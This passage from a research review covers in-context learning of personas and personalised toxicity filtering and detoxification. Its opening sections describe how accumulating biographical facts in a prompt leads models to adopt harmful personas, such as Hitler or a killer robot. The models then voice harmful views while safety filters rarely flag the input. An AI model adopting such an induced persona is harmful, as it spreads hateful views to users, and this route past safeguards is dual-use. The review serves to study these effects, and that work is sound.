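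They tested nine personas on thirteen models. As facts were added, the share of answers given as the described person rose along an S-shaped curve, passing 50% within 3 to 10 facts. With harmless figures, models adopted the identity fully and showed almost no harmful views. With harmful figures, they voiced the figure's characteristic views on unrelated questions, in up to 80% of answers. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, by Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, had also found broad bad behaviour from examples in a prompt, but those examples were themselves harmful.

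Safety filters have little to detect in accumulated facts. They flagged 3% of the inputs containing such facts, compared with 24% to 33% for a direct instruction to the same effect. Rules about whose instructions take priority don't help much either, because the prompt contains no instruction and the model is acting on a character it has inferred.

An earlier post from the same project, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), gives more detail about one harmful persona. Berczi, Kim and colleagues prompted models with non-political facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and taste in music. Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts and almost always after 15. The researchers also asked it five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmful)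 to 100. The average score fell from about 92 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from about 91 to about 74, since many of those questions were unlikely to bring out Hitler's views. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, and its score on the five questions stayed between 70 and 80.

Resistance to one persona didn't carry over to another. When given lines that suggested the killer robot from the first *Terminator* film, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 70% to 79% of the time, and Llama did so about 30% of the time.

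Berczi and colleagues also tried the method on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, all taken from an earlier study of fine-tuning, but even 90 examples produced essentially no change of persona. They think the method works only when the facts point to a coherent character who appears widely in the training text, which a list of birds does not do.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) gives further evidence that a model can't call up a character it never learned. In its tests, models predicted what private individuals, the volunteers in psychology experiments, would do. Putting a volunteer's age, education and similar details before the task, also as questions and answers, hardly improved the predictions, by 0.02 standard deviations at most.

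### A Bayesian account of the S-shaped curve

Why should six facts do so much when two do almost nothing? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that a model treats its context as evidence about which of the "concepts" it learned in pretraining is at work. A persona is one such concept. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that the persona is speaking and $\bar h$ the hypothesis that it isn't. The model's answer is then a mixture,

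$$P(y \mid x, C) = P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid C) + P(y \mid x, \bar h)\,P(\bar h \mid C),$$

and Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$\frac{P(h \mid C)}{P(\bar h \mid C)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)} \times \frac{P(C \mid h)}{P(C \mid \bar h)}.$$

The odds on the persona given the context equal the prior odds (the odds before the context) multiplied by how many times more likely the context is with the persona than without it.

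Take prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and suppose that each fact is four times likelier if the persona is speaking. Each new fact then multiplies the odds by four:

| Facts | Odds on the persona | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 16 to 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 256 to 1,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 6 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 80% |
| 8 | 65,536 to 1,000 | 98% |

Every fact carries the same weight, but the first two barely change the probability, the fifth adds 30 percentage points, and those after the eighth add little. Because of this S-shaped curve, a test with two or three facts could find no effect and miss what happens at six.

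Real models gain less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues add a discount. With $k$ examples,

$$\log \frac{P(h \mid C)}{P(\bar h \mid C)} = b + \gamma k^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. The odds are even when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

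$$k^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the example above, $b = -\ln 1000 \approx -6.9$, $\gamma = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\alpha = 0$, so $k^*$ is just under five. With $\alpha = 0.25$, $k^*$ would be about 8.5.

The full model also includes a term, $a \cdot m$, for activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding a vector of strength $m$ to the network's internal activations as it runs. In this account, steering changes the prior odds, context provides evidence, and their effects add on a logarithmic scale.

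To test this, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say certain things, after showing it up to 128 answers typical of a persona. Three personas had dark traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and two had nihilistic beliefs. They fitted the formula to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities and at 0.97 with the actual crossover points $k^*$. The formula also worked beyond personas, on a task with deliberately swapped labels. Berczi and colleagues found that it also fitted their Hitler curve.

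The fits are impressive, but they don't show that the network carries out Bayes' rule internally. The formula fits average behaviour better than individual answers. It allows for only two hypotheses, and the tests used fairly small models. In the main tests, the examples showed the persona's attitudes directly, which is a simpler case than inferring a dictator's identity from his taste in music.

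The account does explain the failures. If the weights contain no character who would make a list of bird names more likely, the list isn't evidence for any character, however long it is. The account also implies, uncomfortably, that a persona made less likely by safety training can still be reached with more facts. If training lowers the persona's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the undiscounted example needs ten facts instead of five.

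Examples in the prompt can also move a model back towards its usual assistant persona. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a physical form". When the model had been trained for two passes through the data, these answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score. After five passes they recovered only 14%, which would be expected if training had shifted the prior odds too far for a prompt to reverse.

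### Whether the model is only playing a part

In persona induction, the model may simply infer that the user wants role-play and go along with it. Or the facts may change something deeper in the model, so that the persona's values guide its behaviour.

In *Personascope*, a later project by the same group, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) use 30 test items to measure separately how firmly a model claims to be the persona and how far its behaviour moves towards harm. GPT-4.1 said it was Lord Voldemort whether the persona came from facts in the context, a system prompt or fine-tuning. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the model given only facts refused, while the model given a system prompt offered advice in character. They class personas made from facts alone as "surface role-play", which the model drops when asked to. A two-sentence system prompt produced a persona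 at least as deep as fine-tuning did.

This is compatible with harmful views in up to 80% of answers because the studies counted different things. The 80% is the highest rate among nine personas and thirteen models, and it concerns opinions. *Personascope* also counts whether a model helps with harmful requests, which a model can refuse even while voicing a tyrant's opinions.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity and estimates whether the network represents a statement as true. It tested the probe on false claims that a historical figure would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light, which Darwin's contemporaries accepted. When given a system prompt or biographical facts, Llama 3.3 70B talked like the figure, but the probe still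 placed those claims close to other falsehoods. Even after fine-tuning on in-character answers, which had a deeper effect than prompting, the model defended such a claim only 14.2% of the time when told that many experts disagreed. Often it took the claim back while staying in character.

The evidence so far favours role-play, at least for personas that come from the prompt, which suggests that the change is shallow and easy to undo. The change also depends on the model. With a system prompt for Voldemort, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for depth of adoption and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training is the likely reason for the difference.

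Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. The probe may be detecting how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. Asking the model is no more reliable, because the answer depends on how the question is worded. In one set of *Personascope* tests, models acknowledged playing a part 95% of the time when the question was leading and 45% when it was open.

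## Content filters that users adjust with examples

Text in a prompt can also change how a model judges other people's posts. Most platforms run one filter for everybody, and users who find it too strict or too lax can do little about it. Tools for building a personal filter exist, but *Promptimizer* (2025) points out that people usually start with only a vague idea of what they want to avoid. They struggle to turn it into a rule, though they can often judge a particular post by intuition. In-context learning suits them because it can work from just the posts they have judged.

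Zhang and colleagues built their filter this way, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. It covers toxic comments, spam text messages and negative sentiment. They tested the last category on film reviews. Negative reviews are not very harmful themselves, but they stand in for the angry or despairing posts that some users would rather not read.

### A filter in the form of a prompt

Each prompt contains a task description, some labelled examples and the new post. This is a shortened version with invented posts:

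> Classify whether a given text is harmful or benign. Harmful text includes spam and negative messages. Toxic text counts as benign.
>
> Query: WIN a free cruise! Reply YES now. Answer: harmful
>
> Query: Two hours of my life I will never get back. Answer: harmful
>
> Query: See you at six. Answer: benign
>
> Query: That referee is a blind idiot. Answer: benign
>
> Query: Only a moron would park there. Answer:

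The sentence about toxic text and the example about the referee personalise the filter for one user. They should make the model answer "benign" to the last post, which it would otherwise probably block. To block something new, the user gives an example of it labelled "harmful".

The researchers scored the filter with F1, which combines two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of blocked posts that really are harmful, and recall, $R$, is the share of harmful posts that the filter blocks. Then

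$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 combines precision and recall and is closer to the lower of the two, so a filter can't get a high score just by blocking everything. If half of all posts are harmless, such a filter has a recall of 100% but a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of only 67%.

Llama's F1 averaged 97.0% with a separate prompt for each kind of content, compared with 95.9% for BERT, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned for each task. A single prompt for all three kinds, with 192 examples, reached 91.8% because it blocked more harmless text. Adding definitions of the categories raised its F1 to 93.4%.

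### Blocking, unblocking and altered wording

To simulate a user who wants to block a new category, Zhang and colleagues removed every toxic comment from the pool of examples. Given enough examples of spam and negative reviews, the filter still blocked more than 98% of toxic comments. When the prompt had few examples of these, adding one or two toxic comments raised the success rate sharply, and a definition also helped. Using four or eight toxic comments added little. The filter still caught spam and negative reviews about as well as before.

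This is a fairly easy test. Although toxicity was new to the prompt, Llama's training data included plenty of toxic language, and the model could already connect it with the word "harmful". The experiment provides little evidence about requests that the word doesn't cover, such as blocking spoilers for a television series.

Unblocking is harder because the prompt has to override what the model learned in training. The researchers added toxic comments labelled "benign". One or two were enough when the prompt had few other examples, but they lost their effect as the number of spam and negative examples grew. With four or more of these relabelled comments, the filter reliably let toxic comments through. The researchers suggest the other examples had reinforced a link between toxicity and harm, but those examples came only from the spam and film-review collections, so they more likely reinforced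 a general idea of harm.

A definition worked well here too. Stating that toxic text counts as benign, without any toxic examples, worked better than giving one relabelled example without the statement. With the statement and eight relabelled examples, the success rate was about 99% even against 128 other examples. After toxic text was unblocked, the filter handled spam and negative reviews as well as before or slightly better, because the relabelled comments made it less likely to block harmless text.

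The change was specific in that other categories stayed blocked, but the categories themselves are very broad. The toxic comments came from a collection that includes threats and identity-based hate as well as swearing, and a user who doesn't mind swearing may still want to block threats. Zhang and colleagues list finer categories as future work.

The third test was for users who can't name a category but want to block posts like one they have seen. The researchers took 100 harmful texts of each kind and made altered copies with an automatic tool that replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words. Without any related example, the filter blocked 93% of the most heavily altered toxic texts and 85% of the negative ones. Including one altered copy in the prompt raised both figures above 99%. For spam, the filter blocked about 98% without an example and slightly more with one copy. Four heavily altered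 copies pushed the rate below 90%, perhaps because they had so little in common.

These figures measure only how many altered copies the filter blocked. They don't measure whether it also started blocking harmless messages with similar wording, which is the obvious risk of teaching a filter from a single post.

### Real posts from Mastodon

All three tests used tidy public benchmarks. To see how the basic filter would cope with ordinary posts, Zhang and colleagues labelled 3,000 from Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. With 48 benchmark examples in the prompt, F1 fell from 88.7% on the benchmarks to 79.5% on Mastodon. They then tried examples from Mastodon itself, first with labels alone and then with a short reason for each label:

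| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | Harmless posts blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark texts | 72.4% | 88.3% | 20.3% | 79.5% |
| Mastodon posts | 71.4% | 83.6% | 22.4% | 77.0% |
| Mastodon posts with reasons | 96.6% | 80.0% | 1.9% | 87.5% |

Real posts alone made the filter slightly worse, which surprised the researchers. They think real posts are too messy for a model to work out the rule from the labels. About a third of the 3,000 posts got more than one label. For example, the researchers labelled "FUCK this show is so good" both benign and toxic.

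Adding these reasons, which another model (DeepSeek-V3) wrote after seeing the correct labels, nearly eliminated false alarms. But the filter missed 20.0% of harmful posts, up from 11.7% with benchmark examples, so a user who mainly wants to avoid abuse might prefer the benchmark examples despite their lower F1. The new format also made the filter write its own reason before giving a label, so the gain may come partly from that step rather than from the reasons in the examples.

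Recall would probably be lower on an ordinary feed, because the test underrepresents harmful posts that this kind of filter misses. Before labelling, the researchers ran a similar filter on 15,000 posts, then sampled 1,500 of the 2,384 it flagged and 1,500 of the 12,616 it passed. If the first filter in the table flags much the same posts as that one, weighting the two groups by their real sizes would cut its recall from 88.3% to roughly 60%.

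### Judging as a member of a group

Calculating F1 requires a correct label for every post, but people often disagree about what is offensive. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) therefore asked models to predict the judgements of eight groups, each defined by race and gender. They used Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts that records who judged each one. Asian men called 36.6% of the posts they saw offensive, compared with 65.4% for Hispanic women. The groups did not all judge the same posts, so differences between the posts may explain part of the gap.

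Atil and colleagues compared a default prompt, which mentioned no group, with three others:

- The persona prompt named a group and asked the model to imagine how a member would feel about the post.
- The value profile was a description of the group's values in ordinary language. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote it from 14 posts that had divided annotators, seven labelled offensive and seven not.
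- The optimised prompt began as a persona prompt. GPT-4o then repeatedly criticised and rewrote it to improve its accuracy on 100 labelled posts.

They also combined the answers to all four prompts with a support vector machine, a small classifier that they trained on 20% of each group's judgements. For each group, it learns which verdict best fits each of the 16 possible patterns of yes-or-no answers.

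With eight models and eight groups, there were 64 comparisons with the default prompt:

| Method | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 34 | 7 |
| Value profile | 42 | 8 |
| Optimised prompt | 43 | 5 |
| Combination | 58 | 0 |

The value profile and the optimised prompt were about equally good, but each did better for different models and groups, which is why combining them helped. The combination also learned from far more data. For White women, it used 20% of the judgements, or about 6,400, while the value profile used 14. The combination isn't purely in-context learning, because someone has to train the classifier.

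### Why the prompts failed for Hispanic women

For Hispanic women, the persona prompt was significantly worse than the default in two of the eight models and better in one. The value profile was worse in six and better in none. Atil and colleagues found that persona prompts made models answer "not offensive" more often. Hispanic women had called more posts offensive than any other group, so this shift took the models further from their judgements.

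The same shift would help with a group that calls few posts offensive. With the persona prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.82 for Asian men and fell from 0.77 to 0.74 for Hispanic women. Some of the apparent success with Asian men may therefore come from general leniency rather than from anything specific to their views. Leniency can't explain all of the results, because the persona prompt also helped in seven of eight models for White men, who had the second-highest rate of offensive labels. The value profile may also have had a problem, because Gemini was given equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive posts for every group, which would hide differences in how often the groups object.

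Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They tested 23 open models on Reddit comments, using a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (very offensive). Black annotators' ratings averaged 0.052 above the overall mean, but naming that group in the prompt raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models by 0.080, exaggerating a real difference. Naming women raised these models' ratings by 0.039, although women's actual ratings were only 0.003 above the mean. When the prompt named Black, Asian or female annotators, the models matched that group's actual ratings less closely than when it named no group. Models without instruction tuning moved closer to the ratings of nearly every group named.

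The wording of the prompts may explain why the two studies disagree about the direction of the shift. Atil and colleagues defined offensiveness by whether a post could offend *anyone*, so a prompt about one person's feelings narrows the question and should produce fewer positive answers. In both studies, though, much of the shift seems to have little to do with what the named group thinks.

### A group label as a stand-in for a person

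Even a model that knew every group's average perfectly would be a poor guide to one user. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split a person's judgement $y$ of a text $x$ into three parts:

$$y = c(x) + \delta(x, z) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $c(x)$ is how people in general see the text, $\delta(x, z)$ is the shift associated with a demographic profile $z$, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else about the individual. In three collections of ratings, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of disagreement about the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. So $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\delta$.

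Demographic information barely improved predictions for individuals, but it clearly improved estimates of how offensive a group or a whole population would find a text on average. Averaging over $n$ people shrinks the variance of the individual part of their ratings to $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is its variance for one person, while the systematic part remains. A platform could reasonably use a prompt with demographic information to predict how a community will react to a post, but such a prompt is close to useless for a personal filter.

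Value profiles were originally meant to avoid this problem. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, wrote a profile for each individual from that person's own ratings, whereas Atil and colleagues gave a single profile to a whole group. Sorensen and colleagues measured how much each kind of information improved a trained model's predictions of a person's other ratings. The person's own example ratings helped most, and a profile gave more than 70% of the same improvement. Demographics added little except in a survey of political opinions. Sorting people who had rated the toxicity of chatbot conversations into just two profiles predicted their ratings better than their country did. The two profiles differed mainly in tolerance for offensive language.

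Users can read and correct a profile written in plain language. The profile is still a guess, since different values can lead to the same ratings. Some people also won't want a platform to keep a written account of their values.

The filter in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) also learns from a person's own judgements, using the posts they flag. It starts from the typical user's settings and relies fully on the individual only after about 100 rated posts. Zhang and colleagues' filter needed at most eight examples, but its users were simulated. Each simulated user wanted a whole benchmark category blocked or unblocked, and real people are rarely so consistent.

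## Matching a model's language to one person's sensitivity to toxicity

Fitting the language of a model's own replies to one user is harder than filtering other people's posts for that user, because people seldom say in advance which wording would offend them. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) compare seven ways to do this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without changing its weights. Five of these researchers also wrote bachelor's theses on the individual methods at Delft University of Technology, and these theses contain many of the details.

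Adding an instruction and three examples to the prompt produced the replies closest to those users had preferred. But most of that improvement came from using milder language for everyone, and there are good reasons to doubt the score used to represent each person's sensitivity.

### Estimating sensitivity from ratings

The users come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose, many of them controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, with two replies to rate at each turn. Participants got no guidelines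 on what makes a reply good. The models had to keep each reply within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

PRISM has 68,371 rated replies but no direct ratings of toxicity, so Diaconescu and colleagues infer each person's sensitivity. They score every reply with Perspective API on six categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. If user $u$ gave reply $r$ the rating $\rho_{u,r}$, the dislike weight is

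$$d_{u,r} = 1 - \frac{\rho_{u,r}}{100},$$

and the user's sensitivity to category $c$ is

$$s_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_r d_{u,r}\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_{u,r}},$$

where $\tau_c(r)$ is the reply's score on that category. This is an average toxicity score in which disliked replies count for more.

Suppose somebody rated two replies, one at 90 with a toxicity of 0.05 and one at 20 with a toxicity of 0.40. The weights are 0.1 and 0.8, and the sensitivity is

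$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.40}{0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.36.$$

With the two ratings swapped, it would be only 0.09.

### Two ways of changing the prompt

The first prompt method, URIAL, began as a way to make a purely pretrained model behave like an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the assistant version of Llama 2 write answers and checked, token by token, what the pretrained version would have written next. Both versions ranked the same token first in 77.7% of positions. The differences were mostly in stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

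If training mainly teaches style, a prompt might supply it instead. Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a system prompt and three fixed examples with answers in the polite, well-organised style of ChatGPT. With this text placed before the question, pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the assistant versions their developers had trained.

Diaconescu and colleagues use the same layout for a different purpose, since their Llama model already behaves like an assistant. Their prompt contains a general safety instruction, three examples for the user's main category, and then the user's unchanged message. For a user whose main category is threats, the examples show how to handle threatening language carefully.

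A user's main category is the one in which they rank highest relative to other users. Trache (2026) explains in *STEER-Away* that raw scores would put almost everybody in the same category, because general toxicity scores tend to be higher than threat scores. A user at the 95th percentile for threats and the 60th for toxicity gets the threat examples, even if their raw toxicity score is higher. There are only six categories, so URIAL in effect sorts all users into six groups. The examples don't depend on what the user has just asked, unlike the retrieved conversations that Meade and colleagues used to make chatbot replies safer.

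The second prompt method, PBPO, uses a separate model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to rewrite the user's message before Llama answers it. Mistral receives the message and the user's level in each of the six categories, from "low" to "very high". Its instructions are to keep the topic and intent, neutralise harmful wording according to the profile, and not answer the message. PBPO uses much more of the profile than URIAL does, but it can change the user's meaning. *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction* (Florea, 2026), the thesis on both prompt methods, reports that Mistral turned "Gay people shouldn't get married" into a statement that marriage should be available to everyone.

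### Methods that act during or after writing

Three of the other methods intervene while Llama writes:

- Activation steering uses a vector that points from replies that people rejected towards replies they preferred, with an adjustment for each user where there is enough data.
- Classifier-guided decoding checks the likeliest next tokens with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and makes the toxic ones less likely. Categories to which the user is more sensitive count for more.
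- Expert steering runs Llama three times for every token: with the normal prompt, with an added text that calls for respectful language, and with one that calls for hostile language. If $z_B$, $z_E$ and $z_A$ are the scores that these runs give to the possible next tokens, Llama chooses from $z_B + \alpha(z_E - z_A)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Expert steering therefore also depends on text in a prompt, which it uses, much as Self-Debias does, to find out which words to avoid.

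The last two methods rerank replies. Llama generates eight, Detoxify scores them, and the program picks the one closest to a target calculated from the user's profile. One method measures distance in each category separately, and the other accounts for categories that tend to rise together, such as insult and profanity.

### How much closer the replies came

For each of 200 test prompts, Diaconescu and colleagues compared Llama's reply $r'$ with the reply $r^\star$ that the same user had rated highest. The error is the average difference over the six categories:

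$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c=1}^{6} \left|\tau_c(r') - \tau_c(r^\star)\right|.$$

A reply can be wrong by being milder than the preferred one as well as by being more toxic. These are the reductions compared with unmodified Llama, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| URIAL | 47.4% ± 7.0 |
| Activation steering | 34.6% ± 0.9 |
| Classifier-guided decoding | 33.6% ± 8.5 |
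| Reranking, separate categories | 31.2% ± 3.9 |
| Expert steering | 28.9% ± 5.2 |
| Reranking, related categories | 28.5% ± 3.9 |
| PBPO | 28.4% ± 8.6 |

These percentages are large, but the underlying error is small. In Slanina's (2026) thesis on reranking, *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, unmodified Llama had an average error of 0.0198 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the error was similar in the joint study, URIAL reduced it by about 0.009.

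The ranking of the methods below URIAL is also unreliable. At the same strength, expert steering reduced the error by 28.9% in the joint study, 12.65% in Trache's thesis and 2.1% in a validation run on a single sample of prompts. URIAL's lead looks more reliable, since Florea found a similar reduction for Llama (50.6%) and a clear but smaller one for Qwen 2.5 7B (30.9%).

### Separating personalisation from a general shift

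A method can lower the error without adapting to anyone, because most of the preferred replies in PRISM are mild and making all replies milder brings most of them closer to the target. Slanina found that every version of reranking tended to choose replies that were too mild. For example, one user asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women and women of colour, and preferred a direct reply with a toxicity score of 0.24. The reranker chose a vague one that scored 0.02.

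Diaconescu and colleagues therefore test whether each user's replies improved most in the categories where that user is unusually sensitive. For every user they take the list of six sensitivities, $\mathbf{s}_u$, and the list of six reductions that a method achieved, $\Delta_u$. They subtract the average over all users from both lists and compute the cosine of the angle between the results:

$$\cos(\tilde{\mathbf{s}}_u, \tilde{\Delta}_u) = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{s}}_u \cdot \tilde{\Delta}_u}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{s}}_u\rVert\,\lVert\tilde{\Delta}_u\rVert}.$$

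The tilde marks a list with its average subtracted from each entry. A cosine of 1 means the extra reductions fall exactly where the user is extra sensitive, and −1 means the opposite.

Subtracting the averages makes a great difference, as an invented case with two categories shows:

| | Insult | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| This user's sensitivity | 0.05 | 0.04 |
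| Average reduction | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| This user's reduction | 0.032 | 0.009 |

This user is unusually sensitive to threats, but the method removed slightly more insult and slightly less threat for them than for other people. The plain cosine is still 0.92, because everyone's insult scores are fairly high and the method lowers them. Subtracting the averages leaves (−0.01, 0.02) for the user's sensitivity to insult and threat and (0.002, −0.001) for the reductions, and the cosine becomes −0.8.

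The same problem appears in real data. In *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), the median plain cosine was 0.845 when each user's reductions were paired with their own profile, and still 0.765 when they were paired with another user's, so the high score is weak evidence of good targeting.

Diaconescu and colleagues also shuffle the profiles among users to find the median cosine expected by chance. URIAL, PBPO and expert steering scored near that level, so URIAL was among the worst at targeting even though it reduced error the most. Activation steering, classifier-guided decoding and both forms of reranking scored higher. In Slanina's thesis, the two forms of reranking had medians of 0.51 and 0.48 with the averages removed, compared with roughly 0.2 for shuffled profiles.

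A method could also get a high cosine because people who write provocative messages tend to get more toxic replies, which raises their sensitivity scores and leaves more toxicity to remove in the test. But URIAL reduced the error most and still scored near chance, so this effect probably doesn't explain the other methods' better results.

Florea tried to isolate personalisation by removing parts of the prompt. The safety instruction without any examples reduced Llama's error by 41.1%, compared with 50.6% for the full URIAL prompt. The remaining 9.4 points may not come from personalisation either, because removing the examples also removes any benefit they would have had without being matched to the user. A fairer test would have given users the examples for somebody else's category. Florea did something like that for PBPO, where another user's profile reduced the error by 22.8% and the user's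 own profile reduced it by 24.4%.

The methods that did target individual users gained little from doing so on the main measure. With the simpler form of reranking, Slanina got an average error of 0.01432 using each user's own profile and 0.01440 using random other users' profiles, while using the average profile for everyone gave the lowest error, 0.01353. Personalisation did affect how often a reply was more toxic than the user's preferred one in that user's more sensitive categories. This happened in 41.2% of cases with the user's own profile and 44.5% with a random one. That difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. With the other form of reranking, the difference was not statistically significant.

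Diaconescu's (2026) thesis on activation steering, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, reports a similar result. One vector for the whole population produced a lower error than any of the vectors made for individual users, and only its improvement stayed significant after a correction for the number of settings tested.

### Costs in knowledge and fluency

To see whether the methods harmed other abilities, the researchers used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. URIAL had the lowest accuracy of the seven methods, and PBPO was also poor. Florea's thesis gives figures from 1,000 questions:

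| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.6% | 72.4% |
| URIAL | 29.7% | 70.4% |
| PBPO | 36.9% | 42.2% |

Each question has four options, so Llama with URIAL was barely better than guessing. The model can't have lost its knowledge, because its weights had not changed. Florea thinks the examples about toxic language distracted it from the multiple-choice format. The damage is easier to see with PBPO, where Mistral rewrote a question about what the left half of the brain specialises in as "Which part of the brain is primarily associated with which functions?"

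A developer could avoid much of this loss by not applying the method to ordinary questions, as Florea suggests for future systems. The loss also depends heavily on the model, since Qwen lost only two points with URIAL.

The methods that act while the model generates text did far less harm. In Coroi's tests, classifier-guided decoding stayed within 0.7 points of unmodified Llama, although it roughly halved generation speed. Expert steering lost 0.4 points in Trache's tests. Both methods need access to the model's scores for possible next tokens, whereas anyone who can prompt a model can use URIAL.

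The measure of fluency was perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text easier to predict. Expert steering had the lowest perplexity of the seven methods. The two prompt methods also had low perplexity, while classifier-guided decoding and activation steering had moderate perplexity. In Florea's tests, URIAL reduced Llama's perplexity from 42.5 to 4.3. The 42.5 figure varied enormously between samples of prompts, so unmodified Llama was probably producing some very odd text, and part of URIAL's gain may come from tidier output. Bland sentences can also have low perplexity, and no human judges read the replies.

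### Differences between groups

URIAL worked well for White and mixed-race users, while classifier-guided decoding gave large reductions for Asian and Hispanic users. PBPO moved replies to mixed-race users further from the ones they had preferred, which a developer who looked only at the overall average would miss.

These differences may not replicate, however, because some of the groups are tiny. Slanina's test of reranking, which used a similar sample, had 538 results from White users and 36 from mixed-race users. The results by age are a clearer reason for doubt because they conflict between studies. In the joint study, expert steering worked best for people aged 18 to 24 and over 65, and less well for those aged 55 to 64. In Trache's thesis, the same method worked best for people aged 55 to 64 and made replies slightly worse for those aged 18 to 24.

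### What the sensitivity score measures

All of these results rest on $s_{u,c}$, and a little algebra shows a problem with it. Let $\bar\tau$ be the plain average toxicity of the replies that a person rated, and $\bar d$ the average dislike weight. Then

$$s = \bar\tau + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(d, \tau)}{\bar d}.$$

The first term depends only on what the person saw. The second is positive if the person disliked the more toxic replies and negative if the person liked them. In the example with ratings of 90 and 20, the two terms are 0.225 and 0.136.

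Now take two other people, each of whom rated one reply at 90 and one at 20:

| | Toxicity of the reply rated 90 | Toxicity of the reply rated 20 | $\bar\tau$ | Second term | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| Second person | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | +0.02 | 0.05 |

The first person preferred the more toxic reply and the second preferred the milder one, yet the first person's sensitivity comes out about seven times as high. The second term alone would rank the two people correctly.

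Slanina concluded that in PRISM the score mostly reflects how much toxic text a person saw, and only slightly their actual sensitivity to it. People with higher scores were somewhat more likely to choose the less toxic of the replies offered, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.31 depending on the category.

Coroi treats a high sensitivity score as a sign of tolerance, while another thesis from the same project treats it as a sign of sensitivity. One version of Coroi's classifier-guided decoding turns the guidance off for users whose average sensitivity is above 0.03, on the grounds that they have accepted fairly toxic replies before. This version reduced the error by 19.2%, compared with 21.0% when the guidance applied to everyone. Neither interpretation fails badly on the data.

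People may also have disliked a reply for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Coroi found that the replies a user accepted and rejected typically differed by only about 0.0098 in toxicity, which is roughly what random variation in a model's wording would produce. In PRISM's opening survey, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, so many low ratings were probably for replies that were wrong or unhelpful. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants why they had chosen their favourite reply, and each participant wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should behave, which *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised fine-tuning, describes as a "constitution". The sensitivity formula doesn't use the importance ratings, the reasons for choosing a reply or the constitutions.

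Perspective API's scores introduce further errors. When a user asked how many people it would kill, unmodified Llama began its reply by saying that killing even one human being is always wrong, and the reply scored 0.33 for toxicity. The reranker replaced it with "I love everything about humanity", which counted as an improvement because it scored 0.04.

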